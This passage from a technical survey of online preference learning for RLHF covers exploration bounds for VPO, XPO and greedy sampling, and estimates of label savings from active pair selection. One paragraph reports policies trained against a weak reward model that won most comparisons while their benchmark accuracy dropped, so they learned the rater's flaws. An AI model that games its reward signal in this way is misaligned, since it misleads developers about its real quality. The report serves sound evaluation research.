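Suppose there are only two responses, and the better one has a reward 1 higher than the other, so raters prefer it 73% of the time. The reference model generates the better response with probability exp(−1/(2β)).

| β | Reference model writes the better response | Average number of pairs before it appears | Optimal policy writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
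| 0.1 | 1 time in 148 | 74 | 99.3% of the time |
| 0.05 | 1 time in 22,000 | 11,000 | 99.995% of the time |
| 0.025 | 1 time in 485 million | 243 million | Almost always |

Halving β roughly squares the number of pairs. Until the better response appears, the labels don't train the learner to produce it more often. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar worst-case result from the XPO paper. That result also uses two options and a starting policy that is unlikely to sample the better one even once, and the number of samples needed is exponential in 1/β.

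An optimistic learner can escape this wait, because no label contradicts a high reward for the unseen response.

A wide range of rewards causes a separate difficulty. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 8, and the learner compares each with a poor response whose reward is 0. The first loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000, so it takes thousands of labels to tell them apart. If the learner instead compares the two good responses directly, the first wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough. The number of labels needed when comparing against the poor response grows exponentially with the reward range.

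### Two traps for optimistic methods

An optimism bonus does not remove these exponential factors if the learner sends the wrong pairs to raters. Li and Yan report that the existing regret bounds for XPO, VPO and SELM grow like √T but are multiplied by factors exponential in quantities such as r_max/β, where r_max is the largest possible reward. They also prove that the way these methods choose pairs can cause exponentially long delays.

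Their first example targets VPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. The example has three possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and two poor ones with reward 0. The reference model generates each with probability 1/3, while the calibration distribution, which the bonus uses as its baseline for rewards, puts more than half its probability on the good one.

1. With probability 4/9, the first pair contains only poor responses.
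2. The label says nothing about the good response, so the learner can give it any score.
3. The bonus is largest when the good response gets the lowest possible score and a poor one gets the highest.
4. The next policy writes the good response with probability below exp(−r_max/β), so the next pair almost certainly leaves it out too.

With probability at least 16%, the policy loses at least 0.5 in every round after the first, for up to ½ exp(r_max/β) rounds. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. As with length and examples, the learner keeps reducing its uncertainty about the difference between two responses, when the important uncertainty is about how they compare with a third. This failure requires an unusual calibration distribution. If VPO calibrated with the reference model in this example, the good response would have only a third of the weight and the theorem would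 not apply.

XPO avoids this problem by taking one response in each pair from the reference model. Li and Yan's second example shows how that can fail. The reference model nearly always writes a response worth 0, and it writes each of two others, worth r_max and r_max − 2, with probability 1/κ. The response worth 0 keeps losing to both, so the labels fit equally well if both are worth r_max, and the policy chooses each half the time. With κ = 10,000 and r_max = 10, this can last for 10,000 rounds. The proven loss is small, at least 0.01 per round with probability at least 1/64, but it holds for any strength of bonus.

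### Comparing the new policy with the previous one

Li and Yan address this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and by measuring the bonus against the latest policy instead of a fixed distribution. As the current policy improves, the previous policy it is compared with improves too, and the labels give information about the reward differences that matter for the next improvement.

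Li and Yan prove that regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), times factors that are only polynomial in r_max and the number of responses. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.52 and halving the average loss takes about 4.3 times as many labels. With β = 1, it takes eight times as many. They conjecture that regret must grow faster than √T if the exponential factors are removed.

The bound assumes that whenever raters strongly prefer one response to another, the reference model writes the worse one at most κ times as often as the better one. Regret then grows with κ^β, which is only about 2.5 for κ = 10,000 and β = 0.1. By contrast, the second trap suggests that regret under XPO's way of choosing pairs grows at least in proportion to κ.

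This theorem's setting is very different from that of language models. It covers a bandit with no prompts, and its proof treats every response as a separate option, so a label on one gives no information about unlabeled responses. A bound that is polynomial in the number of responses is of little use for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens. Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts for future work.

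### A guarantee for Thompson sampling

Wu and Liu's logarithmic bound for double Thompson sampling has a similar limitation, since it applies to a fixed list of options. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) allows the learner to generalize. The task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and a rater compares two complete attempts. For a language model, a step could be one token. The learner draws a plausible value function from its posterior. This function predicts the total future reward after each possible action.

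They report regret that grows like √T, with further factors for the number of steps and the complexity of the class of value functions. They also find that pairing an attempt from a new policy with one from an older policy balances exploration and exploitation. This is closer to Li and Yan's remedy than to two fresh draws.

The main assumptions are:

- the class contains the true value function, and working backwards from the value of the next step never leads outside the class;
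- the learner draws from the exact posterior;
- regret is averaged over the prior, so the guarantee concerns typical problems under that prior rather than the worst one;
- the chance of winning rises with the difference in total reward at a slope of at least 1/κ, where κ here has nothing to do with the reference model.

An ensemble of ten or 100 heads only approximates a posterior, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the systems researchers have built. The condition on the slope also puts a large factor, κ, in the bound. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the logistic function, but its slope never exceeds ¼, so κ must be at least 4. At a reward difference of 10, κ has to be about 22,000, and it grows exponentially with H. The bound is polynomial in κ, so it still depends exponentially on the reward range.

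### How the penalty makes greedy sampling work

Several recent results suggest that a learner may need neither a bonus nor a posterior. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyze a very simple algorithm:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
2. Collect the label and fit the reward function that best explains all the labels so far.
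3. Make the next policy the best penalized policy for that reward function.

A "greedy" algorithm treats its estimate as correct. Its policy still samples responses at random instead of always writing the one with the highest score, so the method is close to passive sampling with online training.

In an ordinary bandit, a greedy learner can abandon a good option forever after a few unlucky results. The penalty on drift prevents this. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalized policy for any reward function satisfies

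exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(1/β).

With β = 1, a response that the reference model writes 1% of the time keeps a probability between 0.37% and 2.7%, whatever labels have been collected so far. Raters therefore keep seeing it, so if its estimated reward is too low, their labels eventually correct it.

The penalty also makes estimation errors less costly. Without it, overestimating one response's lead by 0.4 can put the wrong response first and lose up to 0.4. With it, the loss depends on the square of the error:

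J(π*) − J(π_r̂) ≤ (1/β) E[(r̂(x, y) − r(x, y))²].

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, π_r̂ is the best penalized policy for r̂, and the average is over responses from a policy between π_r̂ and π*. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, β is 1 and the true gap in reward is 1. If the learner estimates the gap as 1.4, it loses 0.0137. Halving the error, to an estimate of 1.2, cuts the loss by almost three-quarters, to 0.0037.

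Squaring the error changes how fast its total grows. With a single feature, λ = 1, and responses that differ by 1 in that feature in every pair, the width after n labels is 1/√(1 + n). Over T rounds, the sum of the widths grows like 2√T, while the sum of their squares grows like log T. At T = 10,000, the sums are about 199 and 9.8. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling's regret grows like log T under the Bradley-Terry model, matching the best known rate for optimistic methods. They prove the same rate for preferences that no single score can describe, where earlier bounds grew like √T.

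### Penalties other than KL

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, extends the theory to other penalties. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over the reference model's responses, and both directions of KL are special cases. However, the paper's logarithmic bound for this family applies to an algorithm with an optimism bonus. Plain greedy sampling appears only as a baseline in simulations with ten possible responses, where it performs competitively.

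Their second algorithm has no bonus and no explicit measure of uncertainty. It favors responses whose probability would change most if the reward estimate changed slightly. Under the standard KL penalty, this change is proportional to the response's current probability, so the rule reduces to sampling from the current policy. That helps explain why greedy sampling does well under KL. But the algorithm draws both responses this way at most half the time. Otherwise it tilts one draw towards high estimated rewards and the other towards low ones, in case the estimate is badly wrong. They prove that this algorithm's loss shrinks like 1/T once T is large enough.

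### Coverage that improves during training

Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about online DPO with no bonus, which samples both responses from the current policy. They measure how well a policy's samples cover the features that vary under the optimal policy.

Suppose the optimal policy produces a certain kind of response half the time and the reference model produces it once in 1,000 times. A feature that marks this kind of response has variance 0.25 under the optimal policy and 0.001 under the reference model, so the coverage factor is 250. If training on the first batch of labels raises the frequency to 10%, the factor falls to 2.8. Labels in the second batch are therefore about 90 times as informative about the feature as labels in the first, and the next policy covers it even better.

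For a family of policies with known features, Kim and colleagues prove that online DPO needs on the order of C log(1/ε) labels to reach an error of ε, while learning only from the reference model's responses can need on the order of C/ε². Ignoring C and other constants, an error of 0.01 takes 4.6 labels in the first case and 10,000 in the second. This is a theoretical reason to expect online collection to save labels even without deliberately choosing which pairs to compare.

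But both expressions depend on C, the worst coverage factor within the region where the learner starts. In the worst case, C is exponential in the size of the reward differences divided by β. Each batch has to be larger than a threshold set by C, or the improvement may never begin. Even in this theory, choosing pairs deliberately removes the dependence on C that passive sampling has. Kim and colleagues give a method for doing this. Before training, it selects a set of comparisons that covers all the feature differences well, and two rounds of labels are then enough.

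### The size of the constants

Wu and colleagues' 2025 bound for online greedy sampling includes the factor exp(1/β), and they leave open whether that factor is necessary. They also prove a bound for a fixed dataset, which is explicit enough to calculate. The next table gives its values, assuming rewards between 0 and 1, a choice among 1,000 candidate reward functions, 95% confidence and a dataset that covers the reference model's responses perfectly.

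| β | Most that the penalty lets a response's probability rise | Labels that guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 119,000 |
| 0.2 | 148-fold | 1.8 billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000-fold | 78 trillion |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹-fold | 2 × 10⁴⁹ |

These label counts are sufficient but not necessary, and a real learner would probably need far fewer. Still, they show that the guarantee is useful in practice only when the penalty is strong. Li and Yan note that the best values of β for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, were around 0.01 to 0.02.

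The 2025 simulations used β = 1 and six possible responses, so the exponential factor was only 2.7. In that favorable setting, greedy sampling and optimism converged at nearly the same rate, but greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. The simulations do not show what happens when β is small and the reference model rarely writes the best response.

### Finding the best response without learning the whole policy

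Kang (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that even logarithmic regret understates how fast greedy methods learn. Penalized regret compares the whole policy with the optimal one, so it keeps growing while the learner refines the probabilities of responses it already ranks correctly. Kang instead counts only the loss from picking the response with the highest estimated reward. This measure is closer to the best-of-100 test that Dwaracherla and colleagues used.

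By this measure, the total regret of online greedy learning never exceeds a fixed constant. On a fixed dataset, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. Both results rely on the strong assumption that, under every reward function the learner considers, the best response to each prompt scores higher than all others by at least some minimum amount. Kang defends this as a restriction to differences people can notice. With text, though, near-duplicates of the best response can make that margin tiny, and the same problem affects Ji and colleagues' bound.

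The constant can also be huge. For pairs of responses, it contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute centered reward. With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 for β = 1 and about 5.5 × 10³⁴ for β = 0.1.

Kang's simulation again had six possible responses, with β between one-third and 1. The loss from the top-ranked response fell almost to zero well before round 100. Kang searched for a problem with a clear winner and used one where the best response led by at least 0.27 on each of 20,000 prompts. The fitted reward functions included one that scored all responses equally, which breaks the theorem's assumption. As Kang acknowledges, the experiment illustrates the theory but does not verify its conditions.

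### Whether the theorems conflict

The results for and against deliberate exploration are compatible because they describe different stages of learning. The lower bounds describe how long a learner can be stuck before it sees a useful comparison. A logarithmic bound limits how regret grows with T, and its constant can be large enough to include that delay.

The earlier example with two responses fits both. With β = 0.05, a learner that stays near the reference model loses about 0.5 per round and takes 11,000 rounds on average to sample the better response, so its regret is about 5,500. The factor exp(1/β) in the greedy bound is 485 million, so this regret is far below the bound. The example also suggests that greedy sampling can't avoid some exponential factor in the worst case, unless the learner's estimate happens to favor a response it has never seen.

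Greedy sampling should therefore be enough when the penalty is strong, or when the reference model already writes good responses fairly often. Deliberate exploration helps more when β is small and the best responses are rare. Without the penalty, the constant in the greedy regret bound becomes infinite, while the regret of Li and Yan's method still grows like √T.

Language models probably fall between these cases. A label on one response changes the estimates for many others, so worst-case examples built from isolated options may greatly overstate the difficulty. Kim and colleagues note that their coverage factor can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio, and possibly only polynomial. None of these papers measures it for a large model.

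The rates are also a poor guide to reductions in the number of labels as large as those seen in experiments. Two methods can both have logarithmic regret even if one needs ten times as many labels as the other at every level of quality. So even if a theorem shows that greedy sampling matches the rate of optimism, either method could still be much better in practice.

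## How many labels are saved

The label saving is the number of labels a baseline needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the number another method needs to reach the same level:

S(w) = n_baseline(w) / n_method(w).

Here w is the performance level, such as a win rate of 65%. A saving of 10 means that the method does as well with 2,000 labels as the baseline does with 20,000. A method's saving can vary widely with the level, the baseline and what the experiment measures.

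### One experiment, several savings

Suppose an experiment produces these invented results.

| Win rate | Labels with passive sampling | Labels with active selection | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1.3 |
| 65% | 8,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 |
| 68% | 30,000 | 5,000 | 6 |
| 70% | Never reached | 8,000 | No finite number |

Each row is accurate, but a paper that quotes only the 68% row makes the method look far better than one that quotes only the 60% row. A developer with a fixed budget may care more that active selection raises the win rate from 65% to 70% with 8,000 labels.

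The baseline matters just as much. Asghari and colleagues' saving, for example, comes from both online training and infomax. Their infomax version also had a larger reward head, but they found that a larger head did not improve their other algorithms, so infomax's advantage over plain online training comes mostly from the choice of pairs.

The share of labels saved also differs between training a reward model and training a policy. The pairs that cut the labels needed for DPO by five-sixths cut those needed for a reward model by only a third. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* measured only reward models, and leaves open how a reward model's performance affects the language model trained with it.

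The saving can also depend on whether one counts pairs or judged responses. UltraFeedback's procedure has a judge score four responses per prompt to produce one training pair, while Melikidze and colleagues have it score two. If 10,000 of their pairs replace 60,000 of UltraFeedback's, the saving is sixfold in pairs and twelvefold in judged responses.

The next table compares the main results, including one negative result from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compared active and random selection in online DPO.

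| Study | Saving | Baseline | Rater | Model trained | Policy updated during collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | About 10 | Passive sampling | Reward model based on Gemini Pro | Reward heads on Gemini Nano | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 to 5 | Passive online DPO | Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | Yes |
| Melikidze and colleagues, policy | 6 to 12 | Random pairs | AI judge, 235 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | No |
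| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | About 1.5 | Full dataset without active selection | AI judge, 235 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | No |
| Asghari and colleagues | Over 10 | Offline collection | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 billion parameters | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | None found | Random pairs in online DPO | Several reward models and GPT-5 models | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Yes |

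The rows for Liu and colleagues and Oh and colleagues are the most relevant to a developer who already trains online, because both studies compare active selection with passive or random selection in an online loop. Their results range from no saving to a fivefold saving in labels.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues predict that infomax with a million labels would match offline collection with a billion. To get this figure, they fit the same kind of curve to both methods:

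w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b).

The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and b controls how quickly it then approaches 100%. The paper does not give the fitted values of a and b, but the two savings it reports are enough to work out how much the curves must differ.

Let a₁ and b₁ describe infomax, and a₂ and b₂ describe offline collection. The two methods have equal win rates when

(n₁/a₁)^(−b₁) = (n₂/a₂)^(−b₂).

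Solving for n₂ gives n₂ = a₂ (n₁/a₁)^(b₁/b₂). Dividing by n₁ gives the saving:

S = constant × n₁^(b₁/b₂ − 1).

If the two exponents are equal, the saving stays the same however many labels the developer collects. For the saving to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, it has to grow by a factor of 100 while the number of labels grows by a factor of 50. That requires b₁/b₂ − 1 = log 100 / log 50 ≈ 1.18, so b₁ has to be about 2.2 times b₂.

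| b₁/b₂ | Saving at one million labels, if it is 10 at 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 2.2 | About 1,000 |

A small difference in win rate can greatly change the projected saving. Suppose, with invented values, that both methods have a win rate of 70% at the point of the tenfold saving and that b₂ is 0.1. Infomax would then need a win rate of 87.2% at a million labels for a 1,000-fold saving. At 83.3%, the saving would be 71-fold.

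The projection also extends far beyond the data. Asghari and colleagues had 200,000 training prompts and collected one label per prompt, so a billion offline labels is 5,000 times as many as they could test. The formula assumes that both curves keep rising towards 100%, but Dwaracherla and colleagues, from the same group, had noted that a reward model of fixed capacity should eventually stop improving. If infomax leveled off at 79% in the invented example, its saving at a million labels would be about 7, less than at 20,000 labels. If offline collection leveled off at 85% while infomax reached 87%, no number of offline labels would match it, and the saving would be infinite.

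Some evidence suggests that ordinary methods level off. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues, which found that much more preference data brought only insignificant gains with current RLHF techniques. In that case, a very large ratio would be plausible but would save little money in practice, since nobody would pay for a billion labels to get a small improvement. The thousandfold figure is best read as a prediction that the curves will keep separating, and its size depends heavily on the formula.

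### What a simulated rater leaves out

The raters in all six rows of the table were models. Simulated raters let researchers compare many methods under the same conditions, but they differ from groups of people in ways that could change how many labels are saved.

The learner and the rater are often related, as Gemini Nano and Gemini Pro are. Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on a reward model derived from Qwen 3 and used a larger Qwen 3 model as the judge. Related models may represent text in similar ways, which would make the rater's preferences easier to learn than people's. Asghari and colleagues argue the opposite. Their rater is much larger than the policy, so, they say, its choices are more complex than the policy can model, as human choices may be.

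Results can also depend on which model acts as the rater. In early experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, labels from a Skywork reward model made the trained policies significantly worse, even though that model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2 and the judge they eventually used scored 0.744. A higher score on a preference benchmark therefore did not mean that a rater's labels were more useful.

Using the same model to label and to evaluate is riskier. Oh and colleagues did this with several raters but also tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks. With DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, some policies beat their starting point more than 90% of the time while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Judged by win rate alone, these policies would have looked successful. A method that reached the same win rate with fewer labels would have appeared to save labels, even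 though it had only learned the rater's flaws sooner.

### How people could change the saving

If raters make random mistakes with probability ε, a close comparison needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to reveal the same preference, or about 1.6 times as many when ε is 10%. If mistakes are equally common on all pairs, both methods need more labels, but the fraction saved stays roughly the same.

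Active selection changes which pairs people see. Infomax may choose pairs of long answers that differ on a point people find hard to judge. Suppose tired raters make mistakes on 5% of ordinary pairs and 20% of selected ones. Passive sampling then needs 1.2 times as many labels as it would with perfect raters, while active selection needs 2.8 times as many, so a tenfold saving falls to 4.4-fold. Hard pairs also take longer, so each label may cost more. Selection rules that favor pairs with a clear quality gap could benefit instead, because those pairs should be easier to judge.

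Cyclic preferences are a more serious problem. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. Passive sampling collects all three comparisons equally often, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them gives the three responses equal scores. Now suppose an active method has collected many labels on A against B and B against C, but none on A against C. The model scores A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C, so it predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the correct figure is 30%. If every ensemble head has learned the same two gaps, they all make the same wrong prediction, and infomax has no basis for requesting the label that would correct it.

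A simulated rater that draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula can't produce such a cycle, so experiments that use one can't show how often this failure occurs.

Christiano and colleagues collected labels from people in 2017, but they used simulated labels to test their rule for choosing clips. Melikidze and colleagues list an interface for human annotation as future work. In a proper test, the same pool of people would label randomly assigned prompts under both methods, and other people would then compare the finished policies.

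Such a test requires many labels, partly because the evaluation needs them too. Dwaracherla and colleagues reduced noise in their evaluation by using the simulated raters' exact preference probabilities, but people give only a vote. At the usual 5% significance level, it takes about 2,200 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting that one policy wins 53% of direct comparisons. Measuring a saving requires repeating this at several points along both curves.

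### The cost of waiting and tuning

A simulated rater answers immediately, whereas people may take hours or days. Asghari and colleagues update their models after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels take 313 batches. Collecting them would take 13 days of continuous work if each batch came back after an hour, or about ten months if each took a day.

Offline collection can send out every pair at once. Five hundred people who each label 100 pairs a day would finish 200,000 labels in four days. A method that needs a tenth of the labels could take much longer if it has to wait for each batch of labels before choosing the next. Larger batches would reduce the wait, but the pairs in a batch might repeat one another, and the policy would have moved further from the labeled responses by the time the labels arrived. The reported savings don't show how much of the benefit would remain after that delay.

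Tuning also uses labels. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 ensemble settings for each uncertainty-based rule, and different settings can select different pairs. This required no new labels in their simulation because the judge's scores were already available for every response. With human raters, 12 separate runs of 10,000 labels would take 120,000 labels, twice as many as the 60,000 random pairs they were meant to replace. A developer would have to tune the method in simulation and hope that the settings still worked with people. The best settings for DeltaUCB, one of the rules that look for a quality gap, differed between DPO and reward modeling, so one choice may not suit every use.

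### A break-even price for a label

Active selection saves money only if the labels it avoids cost more than the extra computing. Let p be the price of a label, c_A the computing cost per label of the active method and c_P that of the passive one. If the active method needs S times fewer labels, it is cheaper when

p > (c_A − S c_P) / (S − 1).

Melikidze and colleagues report that generating responses from 30 models for about 60,000 prompts took 600 GPU-hours, scoring all the responses took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. If a GPU-hour costs $3 and an average response costs the same under both methods, thirty responses and the selection cost $0.0316 per prompt, while two responses cost $0.002. If the selection method needs one-sixth as many labels, it breaks even when a label costs about $0.004.

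The next table compares 60,000 random pairs with 10,000 selected ones at three label prices. The judge cost about $0.002 per pair, at the same GPU price, when it scored without reasoning first. It was about 15 times slower with reasoning, so its cost is assumed to be 15 times as high. The expert earns $60 an hour and takes five minutes per comparison.

| Rater | Price per label | Random pairs, total | Selected pairs, total |
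|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge without reasoning | $0.002 | $240 | $336 |
| AI judge with reasoning | $0.03 | $1,920 | $616 |
| Paid expert | $5 | $300,120 | $50,316 |

With expert labelers, the computing cost hardly matters, and almost the full sixfold saving remains. Active selection costs more than it saves with the cheapest judge. When the labels are used to train a reward model, the saving was only 1.5-fold, which raises the break-even price to about $0.06, so active selection would lose money with either AI judge.

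These estimates leave out tuning, waiting and the cost of training on the pairs. They also apply only to a method that needs 30 models. Plain online training in Asghari and colleagues' system already generates 16 candidates per prompt. Infomax uses the same candidates and adds only the small ensemble, so its break-even price against plain online training should be very low.

Even compared with offline collection, their system may not generate more text. Offline collection generates two responses for each label and two more for each prompt when it trains the policy, or 800,000 responses for 200,000 labels. Their system generates 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. The number of candidates per label alone can be a misleading measure of how much text a method generates.

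### When random pairs do as well

Oh and colleagues give the clearest recent case against active selection. They trained four models with online DPO, using 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. They compared random selection, which picked pairs uniformly, with a form of APL, which first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Both methods had the same labeling budget and chose from responses generated by the current policy.

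With Qwen3-1.7B and a strong Skywork reward model as the rater, win rates did not differ significantly between active and random selection. With GPT-5-mini as the rater, active selection did worse. Random selection also remained competitive when Qwen2.5-7B learned from three versions of GPT-5, so Oh and colleagues conclude that poor labels don't explain why active selection failed to do better. They suggest that a pretrained model's own responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

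Active selection did help Gemma-2B keep its general ability on the harmlessness task, where some runs with random pairs lost much of it. The next table gives the average change in benchmark accuracy, in points, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Rater for Gemma-2B | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B, a safety reward model | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| DeBERTa | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |

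The large deviations mean random selection failed badly in some runs but not others. The benefit was much smaller with the other two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and it never became a meaningful gain in win rate.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection per cycle of labeling and training. If it had halved the number of labels, it would have saved money only if the labels in each cycle cost more than 18 times as much as the computing for a cycle of random selection. Without a saving in labels, it costs more than random selection no matter how much labels cost.

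This result does not directly apply to ensembles, because a large difference in implicit reward means the policy strongly favors one response, not that its estimate is uncertain. Applied to the mean scores in the five-response example, the rule would select A and D, although every ensemble head gives A at least an 88% chance of winning. Oh and colleagues tested no other active method and no model larger than seven billion parameters. Their win rates with the Skywork rater were only about 50% to 60%, so there was little improvement for any selection rule to speed up.

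Even so, the result agrees with Liu and colleagues' tests of APL on larger models, and Melikidze and colleagues' DPO results show that rules that use an ensemble can also do worse than random pairs. A claim that a method saves labels therefore requires showing that it beats random selection from the current policy's responses.

### Reusing the labels for another model

Developers often keep preference data and train later models on it. Unlike random selection, an active method chooses pairs based on what one particular model has yet to learn, so the data may be less suitable for another model. *ActiveDPO* deliberately selects data suited to one language model, using that model's own implicit reward.

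Melikidze and colleagues found a sixfold saving even though the model used to select the pairs differed from the one trained on them. The ensemble that selected the pairs was based on a Qwen 3 model with four billion parameters, while the policy was a Llama-based model with eight billion. But all the final policies started from the same model, so the experiment does not show how much the saving varies from one policy model to another.

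Their rules may also transfer unusually well because they select pairs with a clear difference in quality, which should be useful to many models. Infomax depends more on the model that does the choosing, because it skips pairs that that model's backbone can't distinguish. A later model with a better backbone could learn from those pairs, but they wouldn't be in the dataset.

Selecting labels saves less when they transfer poorly to other models. As an extreme case, suppose 10,000 selected labels replace 60,000 random ones for one model but are useless for any other, while the random labels work equally well for all. Training three models then takes 30,000 selected labels or the same 60,000 random ones, so the saving falls from a factor of six to a factor of two, and with six models it disappears.
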